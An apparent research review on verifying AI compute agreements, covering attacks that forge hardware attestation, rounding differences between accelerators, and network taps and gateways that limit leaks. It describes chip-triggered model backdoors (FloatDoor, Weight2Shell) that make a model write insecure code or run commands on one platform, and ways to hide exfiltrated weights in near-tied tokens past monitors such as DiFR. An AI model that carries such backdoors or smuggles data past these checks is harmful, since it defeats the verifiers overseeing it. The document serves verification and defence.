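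Without counters, the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Suppose an address holds one bit of a key, and the encrypted value is A7 when the bit is 0 and 3C when it is 1. An attacker who learns which is which can read the bit without breaking the encryption. The attacker can also record A7 and put it back later, and the processor will accept it.

In December 2024, researchers at KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham disclosed BadRAM, an attack that exploits how a memory module reports its size. If the module reports twice its real size, two addresses refer to the same memory location. The processor protects one address while the attacker uses the other. The team used this to make an altered virtual machine pass AMD's attestation. AMD released firmware that checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts.

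Battering RAM, published in 2025 by researchers led by a team at KU Leuven, gets around that check. A small circuit board between the processor and the memory behaves normally during start-up, then redirects addresses. The attack works against both AMD's and Intel's protection, but only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

WireTap and TEE.fail, both published in October 2025 by teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue, record the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory. WireTap recovered the key that an Intel server uses to sign SGX attestation reports. TEE.fail did the same on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory, and used the extracted keys to forge reports for Intel TDX, a newer system that protects whole virtual machines.

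| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Brief access to a memory module; for some modules, an administrator account is enough | About $10 | Altered virtual machine passes AMD attestation |
| Battering RAM | Adding a board to a DDR4 memory slot | About $50 | Reads and changes SGX-protected memory; defeats AMD attestation |
| WireTap | The same, plus control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Extracts an SGX signing key |
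| TEE.fail | The same, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracts signing keys and forges TDX reports |

A prover already has the access that these attacks need, and their cost is negligible beside the price of a single accelerator.

The attacks also weaken GPU attestation, although none of them extracted a GPU's key. A GPU's high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as its processor, so there is no slot where an attacker could add a board. But a verifier usually receives the GPU's report inside another report, which is signed by the server's processor and also identifies the software using the GPU. A prover with the server processor's key can forge the outer report and put a true report from a genuine GPU inside it. The verifier would conclude that the agreed software was running under protection, even though the prover could read or replace everything the software sent to the GPU. TEE.fail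 reports that its forged attestations let someone run AI work without the protections that NVIDIA's confidential computing is supposed to guarantee.

Each extracted key belongs to one processor. A verifier that expected reports from 1,000 different processors would notice if they all carried the same identity. This would slow down a prover that broke into only one server, but the prover could repeat the attack on the others.

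### What the manufacturers offer

Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks are outside their products' threat model, and AMD said it had no plans to release a fix for TEE.fail. That position is defensible for their main customers. A bank that rents cloud servers, for example, worries mostly about hackers and dishonest administrators, and relies on the cloud company to guard the building. But when a verifier is checking the company or state that owns the building, an attacker with physical access is the most important threat.

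AMD takes the same position on its FPGAs. These chips matter for recomputation because Cankaya would build the verifier's network taps from them and install the taps in the prover's data centre. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* covers an attack that uses light to expose the encrypted configuration of 7-Series chips. The attacker needs access to the bare back of the chip and the specialised equipment that manufacturers use to diagnose faults. AMD considers such access outside its threat model and advises customers to use strong physical security and enclosures that show or respond to tampering. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* covers an attack that reads secrets from a chip after lowering its supply voltage, and lists a dozen more product families that AMD was still investigating.

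Cankaya's scheme would still work if a tap's configuration were exposed, since the tap's design need not be secret. A stolen signing key would be more serious, because the prover could send its own hashes in place of the tap's. The prover would still have to invent a plausible record of the data centre's work and supply matching data whenever the verifier asked for a sample. With a forged attestation report, there is no such later check unless someone also recomputes the work.

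Manufacturers have begun to offer stronger protection in some products. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which combine ordinary processors, AI circuits and programmable logic. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD bonds a second piece of silicon with sensors to the back of the main one. If someone damages or removes the second piece, the chip will not start. AMD expects to provide samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028.

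This addresses attacks through the back of the chip, such as the optical one. It would not by itself have stopped the four memory attacks, since none of them involved opening the processor. Another AMD product, the Versal Premium Gen 2, may help against those. ServeTheHome reports from the Hot Chips 2026 conference that it can encrypt its memory with rolling counters, which prevent an attacker from putting back an old value. AMD has thus restored on a smaller chip the kind of protection that its server processors lack.

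Neither product is a server processor or a data-centre GPU. They could be useful in the verifier's own devices, such as network taps, if the verifier trusts AMD and its factories. A state that does not trust them would gain little, because the shield is another piece of silicon that it cannot inspect.

### Guarded buildings

If a chip cannot protect its key from physical tampering, guards might keep attackers away from it. Cankaya assumes that the two sides will monitor the data centre's outer perimeter and cables, who enters, and which devices they touch. Sensors would raise an alarm if the servers gave off suspicious radio signals or sounds. Inspectors would check the analog parts at random and take some to a laboratory. Cankaya uses seals and tamper-resistant chips only as extra protection, and doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that a capable adversary has not tampered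 with unguarded hardware.

Guards would make the memory attacks much harder, since an attacker has to add a board to the server and connect recording equipment to it. The guards must answer to the verifier or to both sides, because the prover could order its own guards to look away. They would also have to be there almost all the time. Guards who watched a server for 99.9% of a five-year life would leave it unwatched for about 44 hours, and the Soviet technicians who bugged the American embassy's typewriters needed about half an hour for each one.

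The bigger problem is that guarding may begin too late. A guard can keep a prover from altering a server after the agreement starts, but the prover may have copied the key before then. The owner cannot replace an accelerator's permanent key with a new one under an inspector's supervision, so for accelerators already in use, a verifier would have to assume that the prover had never extracted the key. New chips could go straight from the factory to a guarded building, if the verifier also trusted the factory and the people who transported them.

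Enclosures like the one proposed for FlexHEG could reduce the number of guards needed. But to stop attacks like TEE.fail, an enclosure would have to surround the accelerator, any server processor that signs reports, and that processor's memory modules. Technicians routinely replace faulty modules, so each repair would require opening the enclosure under supervision or installing a new sealed unit.

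Guards can't stop attacks that need no physical access. Google's researchers exploited an AMD flaw to load their own microcode using only administrator access, which the prover's staff have through the network. Guards also can't show that a chip was clean when it arrived.

Both views therefore require physical security. Attestation requires it for every server that signs a report, starting before the prover first owns the server. If the verifier relies on recomputation instead, physical security must cover its taps and a small sealed room from the time it installs them. The verifier can build its devices itself and replace their keys whenever it has doubts.

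### Tests that would settle the matter

A blind trial on current chips would show whether inspectors can establish that an accelerator is clean. The organisers would give several laboratories chips made with a recent process, along with the design files. Some chips would contain trojans, including changed dopants, analog trojans like A2 and swaps between lookalike cells, and others would contain none. If a laboratory found all of 60 planted trojans, its miss rate for trojans of those kinds would probably be below 5%. The number of false alarms and the cost per chip would show whether inspectors could use the method in practice. A chipmaker would still have to agree to give its design to a rival state's inspectors, and no experiment can settle whether it would.

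Key secrecy should be tested in a contest where the attackers own the machines, as a prover would. Independent teams would receive complete servers, with as much time and equipment as they could reasonably use, and try to make a verifier accept a false report. TEE.fail has in effect already shown that attackers would win this contest on current Intel servers. The contest would be more informative for a server whose memory encryption uses counters, or for an accelerator that signs its own reports without relying on a server processor.

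One forged report would prove that the key was not safe. If every team failed, the organisers would know only that an attack costs more than those teams could spend. A state might spend a hundred times as much and tell nobody that it had succeeded.

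## Can a false result pass as a rounding difference?

With recomputation, the verifier does not have to trust the prover's chips or their keys, but honest machines must give the same answer, and AI accelerators often do not. A prover caught with a wrong result could therefore blame rounding, and the verifier would need a way to tell whether that was true.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round as they add, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a common 16-bit format. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding the third gives 1. Adding the last two first should give −65,503, but the format can represent only every 32nd whole number in that range, so the computer stores −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

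Each entry in a matrix product can be a sum of thousands of terms, and an accelerator adds many of them in parallel. The circuits fix part of the order. For example, one unit in NVIDIA's A100 adds eight products to a running total in a single step. Software decides how to divide up the rest of the sum, and usually picks whichever way keeps the chip busiest. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya measured which changes alter a language model's internal values:

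| Change | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Another card of the same model | None |
| H100 to H200 (same chip generation) | None |
| A100 to H100 | Different |
| Giving each chip different layers of the model | None |
| Splitting each layer among several chips | Different |
| Number of requests processed together (batch size) | Usually different, but none for prompts above about 4,000 tokens |
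| NVIDIA software version 12.8 to 12.9 | None |
| NVIDIA software version 11.8 to 12.1 | Different by 1% to 5% |

When Cankaya kept all of these the same, nearly every model gave bit-for-bit identical results each time. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software lets parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

An operator cannot easily keep run conditions identical, because batch size depends on how many customers are waiting. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same question over 1,000 runs, although it was set to always pick the most likely token.

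Rounding can even reverse a one-word answer. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) ran the same model weights on three systems, without tampering, and asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "yes" was 38% on an A100, and 50% or 56% on an H100, depending on the software.

Suppose a verifier accepts any probability within 20 percentage points of its own. All three systems would pass, but a prover could reverse any answer whose true probability was between 30% and 70%. A tolerance of one percentage point would prevent nearly all such cheating, but whichever of the three systems the verifier used, it would reject honest results from the other two. Badash and colleagues warn that checks that treat such differences as negligible have no formal guarantee, and that nobody has shown they can withstand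 a provider who deliberately exploits them.

### Scoring the differences

DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, makes cheating harder by using the prover's random numbers. A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called the temperature controls the amount of noise, and higher temperatures add more. The noise is generated from a starting number called a seed, so a verifier with the same seed, weights and settings can work out which token the prover should have picked.

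Suppose the totals are 6.3 for "Paris", 6.2 for "Lyon" and 3.2 for "Rome". If the prover claims it picked "Paris", DiFR gives the token a score of 0. "Lyon" scores 0.1 because it fell short by that amount, which a small rounding difference could explain. "Rome" scores 3.1, which is more suspicious. The verifier feeds the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating the text again.

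The verifier then averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. It sets the threshold by scoring output from machines it knows to be honest and choosing a value that few honest batches exceed. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models this way, collecting about a million tokens for each model and setting. Their hardest case was Qwen3-30B-A3B, with A100s and H200s both counted as honest. The table shows how well DiFR separated false output from honest output at thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

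| Substitution | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory of earlier text compressed to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

DiFR missed the temperature change because the change had a smaller effect than the differences between honest runs on the two types of GPU. When the prover and verifier both used H200s, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A prover that secretly runs a compressed model would therefore have little chance of avoiding detection for long, even if the verifier has different hardware.

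A 1% false-alarm rate may still be too high for an agreement between states. Checking 1,000 honest batches would raise about ten false alarms, which would need a further test to resolve. Honest software can also differ by more than a dishonest substitution. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same model honestly on different software, from Hugging Face. The average score for this software, leaving out tokens that the verifier's settings ruled out entirely, was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the substituted 4-bit model. They excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main set of honest machines, and argue that users must decide which differences to accept.

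Something similar happened in a test of five companies that offer Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Output from Groq was close to what the company advertised. Output from Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but both used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that the provider did something different from the verifier, but the difference may be innocent.

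DiFR is least useful against a single false word. When an H200 checked honest output from an A100, about one token in 1,000 scored above 4, which is higher than the score for "Rome" in the example. A prover that changed one decisive token in a safety report from "fail" to "pass" might therefore pass the change off as rounding. The change would barely affect an average over thousands of tokens. By giving more weight to rare, large scores, Karvonen and colleagues detected a simulated fault that affected one token in 100, but they needed 10,000 tokens to do it. A prover can also hide data in its answers by choosing between nearly tied tokens.

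For more sensitive checks, the prover can record a compressed sample of the model's internal values. Using these samples, Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. However, a match shows only that the model would produce those values when reading the text. The prover could have written the text some other way and run the model on it afterwards.

The DiFR paper reports one fairly simple test of deliberate evasion, in which a compressed model ran at a temperature low enough to make its output look as predictable as the original's. This got past a cruder check based only on how likely each token was, but not past DiFR. A state would probably put much more effort into evasion.

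### Fixing the order in advance

If all machines add numbers in the same order, the verifier needs no tolerance. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) replaces the standard arithmetic software with versions that guarantee this order. For each entry of a matrix product, the chip adds the terms one after another in a fixed order, but it can still calculate many entries at once because each is a separate sum.

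When two machines' results still differ, Verde uses refereed delegation to trace the difference to a single operation. The verifier can repeat that operation with about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The fixed order prevents the chip from using all of its parallel circuits. On an A100, a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters took 58% longer to run and 67% longer to train. The 8-billion-parameter version took 98% longer to run and 126% longer to fine-tune. The slowdown was larger on smaller chips. On a T4, the 1-billion-parameter model took 374% longer to train.

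These figures probably understate the overhead for a large AI company. Verde supports only 32-bit numbers, and the comparison is with ordinary software that also uses them. Companies usually run large models in 16-bit or smaller formats, which are faster. Verde also works with only one GPU per machine, whereas the largest models need many. Its fixed order is therefore practical for small models or occasional audits, but a company would be unlikely to accept it for a whole data centre.

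An option with less overhead is to remove only the effect of batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* cites software from Thinking Machines Lab that does this but reduces the chip's output by about 20%, and a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek that its own version has very little overhead. The verifier still needs a way to match the prover's type of chip.

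### Reproducing the original order

Cankaya leaves the prover's fast software as it is and makes the verifier reproduce its rounding. The prover records five things:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format it used
- how it divided the model among chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size for each pass through the model

The first four seldom change, and the batch size adds only one number per pass. The verifier can then repeat the work on the same type of chip or imitate that chip on an ordinary processor.

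To show that imitation is possible, Cankaya wrote a program that copies how an NVIDIA chip rounds at each step. Some of this rounding is specific to the chip. For instance, accelerators approximate exponentials and square roots with built-in tables, so Cankaya ran the possible inputs through the chip and saved the outputs. The program also had to copy how NVIDIA's software divides each sum into pieces.

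The test model was Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters. Half of each layer consists mainly of three large matrix multiplications, and the program predicted the output of this half bit for bit on an A100, an L40, an L40S and an H100. The other half, called attention, is more complicated. Cankaya tested the program's predictions for attention on an A100 with a 4,000-token text, and all 71 million values matched.

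Those results were for an open NVIDIA software library. In tests on the A100, L40S and H100, the program also matched the closed library that most people use, with one exception. On an H100 with a text of only 100 tokens, 38% of the values in one step differed because the library switched to an undocumented method. An exact match depends heavily on the order. On an L40, replacing the closed library's order with the open library's changed up to 71% of the values in one step, though usually only in the last digit or two.

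Badash and colleagues independently reproduced the matrix multiplication of three generations of NVIDIA chips in three number formats. To infer the order of addition from the chips' outputs, they gave some terms large values that cancel out and made the rest tiny. If the chip adds the large terms together first, they cancel and the tiny terms survive. Otherwise, the tiny terms are lost to rounding. By testing every possible group of terms, the researchers reconstructed the whole order. Their program then matched the chips exactly when multiplying 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. This makes Cankaya's result more credible, at least for matrix multiplication.

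The workload seems manageable if the verifier checks only random samples. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could repeat 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, for a model using 100 billion parameters per token. Imitating the chip would take at least ten times as much work, or 30 processors. Ten times as many requests, each 100,000 tokens long, would need about 2,750 processors. These figures are calculations, not measurements, and the expert Baker and colleagues interviewed expected imitation to take far more work.

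In the scheme with several clusters in a sealed room, the clusters are supposed to come from different makers, but chips of different types round differently. Exact imitation solves this problem. If each cluster can imitate the prover's chip, a state could use its own slow processors and still expect an exact match.

The method has not yet covered the most important workloads. Cankaya did not imitate mixture-of-experts models, although most of them gave identical results when run repeatedly on the same GPUs. The tests also excluded training and chips from other companies. Some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, and the developer would have to replace it before the method could be applied to training. DeepSeek already prefers predictable methods for training because they make faults easier to find.

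### Models that behave differently on different chips

The HAMLOCK backdoor of Amgain and colleagues required altering both the accelerator and the model. Rounding differences allow a similar attack on ordinary chips. The attacker only has to know what kind of chip will run the model and change the model before someone installs it, for example by uploading an altered copy to a public platform. Because of these attacks, it isn't safe to assume that two machines with the same weights are running the same model.

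Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, attacked three image classifiers. They changed each model until a chosen image was almost exactly tied between two labels, then made further tiny changes until the model gave one label on one GPU and the other label on another. Across five NVIDIA GPU set-ups, this worked in at least about 94% of attempts for every pair, except that two A100 set-ups gave identical results on one of the models. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

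Making exactly one of the five set-ups misclassify the image was harder, with success rates from 64% to 99%. Each backdoor also worked only for images chosen in advance. The attackers could plant up to four backdoors in one model with success rates above 50%, but the attack became ineffective with more than four.

Möller and colleagues also tested several defences. Changing the batch size stopped some backdoors but barely affected others. Running the model at lower precision cut the success rate to between 10% and 25%. Adding noise to the image worked only when there was a lot of it, and that much noise might also reduce the model's accuracy. The best defence was to train the model a little more on clean data. After one step of this training, at most 6% of the backdoors still worked.

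Extra training is useful to a company that has downloaded someone else's model, but less so to a verifier, because a prover that planted the backdoor will not volunteer to remove it. It would also change the weights, so the model would no longer match its commitment and would need new safety tests.

In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to language models and removed the need for a chosen input. They trained Qwen3-4B to enlarge the rounding differences between two platforms, then to change its behavior based on the enlarged difference. Given the same requests, the altered model was three times more likely to write code with security flaws on the target platform than elsewhere. Its scores on two standard ability tests were similar across platforms. The attack worked on several kinds of hardware, including NVIDIA GPUs, Google's AI chips and ordinary server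 processors.

In *Weight2Shell*, a November 2026 demonstration by the security company CertiK, researchers typed the greeting "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, an AI agent that had permission to run commands. The Calculator program opened when the model behind Codex ran on a Mac, but when the model ran on an A100, the agent only replied politely. The weights had identical hashes on both machines.

This attack relies on how chips handle extremely small numbers, rather than on the order of addition. CertiK doubled 4,096 numbers of size 2⁻¹³⁰ on each machine. The A100 gave the correct answer every time, while the Mac always gave 0. The researchers then trained the model so that such a tiny number helped determine its behaviour. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), they used the method both to make a model answer requests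 it would normally refuse and to block a command on one machine but not the other. In the Calculator example, the A100 keeps the number, which blocks the command. The Mac changes it to 0, so the command goes ahead.

### What a verifier on another chip would see

If a prover commits to a model with one of these backdoors and the verifier runs the agreed safety tests on a different chip, the model can pass with a correct hash and then behave harmfully on the prover's own chips. Loose and colleagues describe this as a gap between the machine that checks a model and the machine that serves it. CertiK advises auditing a model on the system where it will run, but in a dispute between states that system belongs to the prover.

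If the verifier instead recomputes a sample of the prover's answers, it has a better chance of noticing a false result. A command to open Calculator is very different from a polite greeting, so a check with a reasonable tolerance should detect it. The image backdoors are much harder to catch this way. The two labels are nearly tied on both chips, so the verifier would see a different label but only a tiny difference in the underlying scores. Honest rounding looks the same, so a check that tolerates small differences would let the false label pass.

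One advantage of imitating the prover's chip exactly is that the verifier can run the safety tests as that chip would, without using it. The tests would probably detect the flaws that the FloatDoor model writes into code, because those flaws appear in response to ordinary requests. They would miss an image backdoor unless they happened to include the chosen image.

Second, the prover can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding. If it secretly changed the weights or software, or if a trojan altered a result, the recorded values would not match. The prover could still blame a hardware fault. Repeating the calculation on the prover's machine would help test that claim, since a temporary fault would be unlikely to produce the same wrong bits twice.

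However, an exact match proves only that the prover ran what it declared. If the declared model has a backdoor, the verifier's imitation of the prover's chip will reproduce the bad answer and the audit will pass. The verifier should therefore also imitate a second type of chip and investigate large disagreements between the two. Models without backdoors also produce some large disagreements, so the verifier would need to know how many to expect.

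A verifier that replays the work on another chip without imitating the original will miss some false declarations. Cankaya compared A100 and H100 results to see which false declarations stood out from the normal difference between the chips. Changing the method of compressing the weights produced a difference 21 to 27 times as large as normal, and changing the attention method produced one 5 to 10 times as large. The comparison did not detect a false batch size or a false division of the model among chips, so a prover could add undeclared requests to a batch. Checking for an exact match can reveal a false batch size in many cases, but not for long prompts, where batch size has no effect. It also can't reveal what the other requests in the batch contained.

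Rounding can also help confirm which system the prover used. Wimbauer and colleagues sent questions to 30 combinations of software and GPU and tried to identify each one from its text answers alone. When the models always picked the most likely token, they identified the software and the type of GPU every time, with as few as 113 questions. At a temperature of 0.9, they identified the GPU in 58% of cases, compared with 33% by guessing. However, the tests did not include a prover trying to fool them, and the method could not separate chips that round identically, such as the H100 and H200.

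The prover must also record its settings before it knows what the verifier will check. Otherwise it could try different batch sizes and software versions until one produced the answer it wanted. In the World Cup example, changing the software was enough to turn a tie into "yes". A long list of internal values is much harder to match by trial and error than one word, so the prover should also commit to a hash of those values.

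### A trial with a hostile prover

Researchers should first measure how often exact imitation fails on honest work. Cankaya prepared the program for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips but reported results only for older ones. A useful trial would cover Blackwell, mixture-of-experts models, training, and the 8-bit and 4-bit number formats that companies now use. It would also have to be large. If a verifier checks 3,000 honest samples a day and 0.1% fail to match, it will make three false accusations a day. Three million honest samples without a mismatch would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, which at the same volume means fewer than about one false accusation a year.

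The organisers should then give a separate team full control of the prover's machines. The team would choose the weights, software and batches, know exactly how the verifier's check works, and try to get specific false results accepted. These should range from the output of a different model to a one-word change in a safety report. For DiFR, the most informative measurement would be the share of one-word changes that pass when the threshold is set to flag at most 1% of honest batches. If that share is high even when the prover and verifier use the same type of chip, a verifier should use DiFR only to detect widespread substitution and require an exact match for any result that matters individually.

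## Correct answers with hidden leaks or undeclared work

A machine can answer every request correctly, down to the last bit, and still leak secrets or run undeclared jobs. Recomputing its answers won't reveal either, so a verifier also has to account for everything that leaves the data centre and for what the chips do between requests.

Hidden leaks and undeclared work overlap as problems, because undeclared work is of little use to a prover that cannot get the results out. For example, a secretly trained model has to either leave the data centre as weights or answer questions from outside over the network cables. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya therefore argues that a verifier would need no taps inside a data centre if it could perfectly capture and check all traffic between the data centre and the outside world.

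### Recording the outside traffic

In Cankaya and colleagues' design, glass splitters copy the traffic on the outside cables, and a network tap sends the verifier only hashes of that traffic. The prover keeps the data for later audits.

Suppose each hash covers 150 network packets with one token in each, and the data centre sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier asks about this hash, the prover must supply both requests and both answers, and an audit must rebuild exactly those 150 packets. If the prover had sent an undeclared message among these packets, it would have to supply that message too.

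The hashes could reveal secrets if each one covered too little text. A verifier could recover a single hashed token by hashing each of the roughly 200,000 tokens a model can produce and seeing which hash matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one bitcoin-mining chip could guess up to about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together.

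Storing the traffic is affordable, even if each token is wrapped in 200 bytes of formatting. At that size, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produced 200 million tokens a second would fill 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The prover may fear that the verifier's tap sends out more than hashes, so a splitter on the tap's output gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover computes the same hashes from its own records and compares them with this copy. A malicious tap could still hide a signal in the timing of the hashes, so a device controlled by the prover forwards them on its own schedule. Another splitter lets the verifier's tap confirm that this device has not changed the hashes.

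### Removing hidden signals from the traffic

A prover can also hide messages in parts of the traffic that no recomputation can reproduce. Each packet has a header with delivery information, and some header fields can take almost any value. The timing of packets can carry a message too. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could convey up to 19 bits every 10 milliseconds, or about 1,900 bits a second, just by varying the number of packets on a 100-gigabit link. Changing the order of packets from different connections could convey far more.

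Their gateway sits in the path of the traffic and removes both kinds of signal. It sets unused header space to zero. Some other fields must be unpredictable to stop outsiders from hijacking the connection, so the gateway fills them with random numbers that both sides generate together through a coin-flip protocol. Both sides can check through splitters that it used the agreed numbers. The gateway then holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, sending a fixed number for each connection in a fixed order. Users would hardly notice the delay, since a language model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

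The prover could still secretly leak a little data, for instance by pretending that a machine had failed and choosing where to cut off an answer. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs might have about 96 real failures a day. If each answer could stop at any of 8,000 tokens, the stopping point could convey 13 bits, or about 1,200 bits a day in total. Leaking a one-terabyte model at that rate would take more than 17 million years.

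Outside taps would be cheap compared with the data centre. Cankaya calculates that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits of answers a second. The programmable chips and optical parts to handle 100 times that traffic would cost about $885,000, or about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 cluster. The $885,000 covers only materials, and nobody has published measurements of how much other traffic crosses the edge of a real AI data centre.

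Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. Other researchers have built devices that clean headers and timing at full speed, but those devices were designed for owners who trusted them. The new part of the design, in which two rivals check each other's processors, has only been described and simulated.

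### Why links inside the cluster are harder

Outside taps record only what goes in and out. Taps on the links between accelerators could capture intermediate values that identify each computation, which would help if the prover bypassed the gateway.

These links carry far more data, and the prover could not practically store it all, so the verifier would have to capture random samples. The links also tolerate almost no delay, which rules out a gateway that holds packets back. A passive splitter adds no delay but dims the light, and one common type of fibre has no suitable amplifier, so the operator might have to replace the optical parts at both ends.

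Many chips within a rack communicate over copper wire, and a splitter cannot copy the signals on it. A tap would have to read each electrical signal and send it on again. Developing such a tap requires help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects it to take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

Traffic between neighbouring chips may also never reach a tap higher up in the network. Google connects more than 9,000 of its accelerators into a single pod. A whole training run for a leading model could take place inside one pod without sending any traffic past a tap on the links between pods.

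Cankaya estimates that taps on the links to storage would cost about 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's total, and taps on the optical links between accelerators 0.2% to 1.5%. Cankaya would install the outside taps first and the storage taps second, since storage traffic shows which models and datasets the machines load. Manufacturers are increasingly connecting chips with copper, so taps on the remaining optical links will cover a shrinking share of the traffic.

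### How predictable answers limit a leak

Even with perfect taps and a perfect gateway, the prover can hide a message in the wording of its answers. The size of the message depends on how many choices the verifier would accept. A free choice between two tokens conveys one bit, a choice among eight conveys three, and a single acceptable token conveys nothing.

Qwen3, a family of open models, has about 152,000 possible tokens, so a prover free to send any of them could convey about 17 bits per token. A verifier that repeats the calculation with the same random seed, as in DiFR, leaves the prover almost no choice of token, except where two tokens are nearly tied and rounding can change which one is selected.

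Suppose 2% of tokens are near-ties, with two acceptable choices each. In a 1,000-token answer, the prover can then choose between tokens in 20 places and convey 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token. Without the check, it could convey about 17,000 bits in the same answer.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use those numbers as a simplified picture and then measure the limit on real models. They consider a company whose own server is under an attacker's control. They ran 500 real user prompts through four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and sorted the tokens into three classes:

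- A safe token is one that rounding could explain. It can convey only as much as a choice among all the tokens the verifier would also have accepted.
- A suspicious token is hard to explain by rounding but is still among the model's top eight or so. It can convey up to 3 bits.
- A dangerous token is neither, and can convey the full 17 bits.

Adding up these amounts gives an upper limit on the leak, whatever code the attacker uses. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was below 0.5% of the maximum possible without checking, or roughly 0.1 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days with checking, compared with about a day without it.

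That 200-fold slowdown is relative to an attacker who can send any tokens, which would produce gibberish that a simple filter could catch. Readable text has room for much less than 17 hidden bits per token, so the check would slow an attacker who keeps the text readable by a smaller factor. The time needed to leak a model also depends on how much the data centre sends. Cankaya and colleagues apply the limit of 0.1 bits to 200,000 GPUs at full capacity and get 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest channel that their gateway leaves open. Replaying the chip's rounding exactly could close most of it.

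The limit also assumes that the traffic log is complete, that nobody can predict which answers the verifier will check, and that data cannot leave the building any other way. The paper reports the false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its main text. Even if only 0.01% of honest tokens raised an alarm, about one in ten honest 1,000-token answers would contain a false alarm.

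### Turning small discrepancies into an alarm

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest alarm based on this method, which goes off at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers, it had gone off for at least 98% of honest servers, because they occasionally pick a low-ranked token at random and a rounding difference at that point looks dangerous. It also missed every attack by an attacker who did not know the random seed, because that attacker chose only among highly ranked tokens, which never count as dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine tokens into an alarm, so the failure does not affect their limit on the leak.

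Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replaced this alarm with one that works like a series of bets. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch too large to be a near-tie. The monitor starts with one point, multiplies its points by 5.5 after each answer with such a mismatch, and halves them after each answer without one. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the points do not grow on average. A theorem from 1939 guarantees that the chance of an honest server ever reaching 200 points is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. If a leak raised the share of answers with mismatches to 40%, the points would typically pass 200 after about 20 answers.

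The actual monitor adjusts its stakes as it goes and combines seven such bets, each for a different size of mismatch. Its overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, as long as the requests and software stay similar to those used to measure the honest rate. In tests, it caught every attack by an opponent who lacked the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

An attacker who knows the seed can restrict the message to near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught such a leak at 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught one at 0.030 bits per token within the 250 answers tested, because honest runs of that model produce more large mismatches. Longer monitoring might catch it, but at that rate an attacker needs only about 8,400 tokens to leak a 256-bit encryption key. These methods are therefore much better at protecting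 large files of weights than short secrets.

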